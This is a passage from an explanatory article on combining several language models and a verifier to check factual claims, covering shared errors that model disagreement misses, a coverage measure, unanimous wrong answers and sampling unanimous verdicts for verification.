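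However, sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often, not from choosing which claims to send. The combination also approved 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra, which matters to a newsroom trying not to publish false claims. Confidence may be more useful on general judging tasks, where *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar method was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of its cost.

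### Errors that nobody disputes

A system that calls its verifier only when models disagree never checks the errors they agree on. In Do Rosario and Atef's data, the two models disagreed on 75 claims and were both wrong on another 66. A perfect verifier called only on the disagreements would miss all 66 errors, which make up about 16% of the claims the models agreed on.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measure how many errors a second model reveals by disagreeing. Considering only false claims, they calculate

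coverage = 1 − (share that both models accept / share that the better model accepts)

Coverage is the share of the better model's errors that disagreement reveals. If the better model accepts 10% of the false claims and both models accept 6%, coverage is 0.4. Across pairs drawn from 15 open models, average coverage was 0.39 or 0.43, depending on the method used to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted changed by less than one percentage point when the models came from different families.

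Unanimous wrong answers are much more common in some studies than in others. In *Unanimously Wrong*, eight answers from one model agreed on 29% of the questions in the hardest medical set, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four different models were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on only six of 198 science questions, and two of those six were grading mistakes.

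Requiring high confidence as well as agreement helps. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) has two models compare a claim with its source document, and calls a third unless both find the claim supported with high confidence. The first two settled 20% of 29,320 claims this way and were right on 98.7% of those, but the third model still had to read the other 80%. The benchmark also supplied the documents, so the result does not cover cases where a search had missed the decisive document.

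Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without any labelled data. If two models both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues could expose 30–78% of the shared errors in written answers this way, after removing the models' general tendency to answer "yes". But this check misses errors that the models make consistently. For example, two models that both rely on the 2008 figure for Nigeria would reject the claim that 52% of the population is urban and accept its opposite.

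Such cases need outside evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* tested each unanimous answer by searching for evidence against it and asking the model again. It also checked whether the eight explanations supported each other. The system kept only the answers that did well on these tests. These covered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and had an error rate of 9.0%, compared with 13.4% for all unanimous answers. The search for counter-evidence took a median of 114 seconds per question, longer than the 72 seconds needed to generate the answers.

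If checking every unanimous verdict takes too much time or money, a system can send a random sample to the verifier. A sample of 100 unanimous verdicts from Do Rosario and Atef's two models would contain about 16 errors. Errors outside the sample remain uncorrected, but the operator can estimate how common unanimous errors are, which isn't possible from the votes alone.
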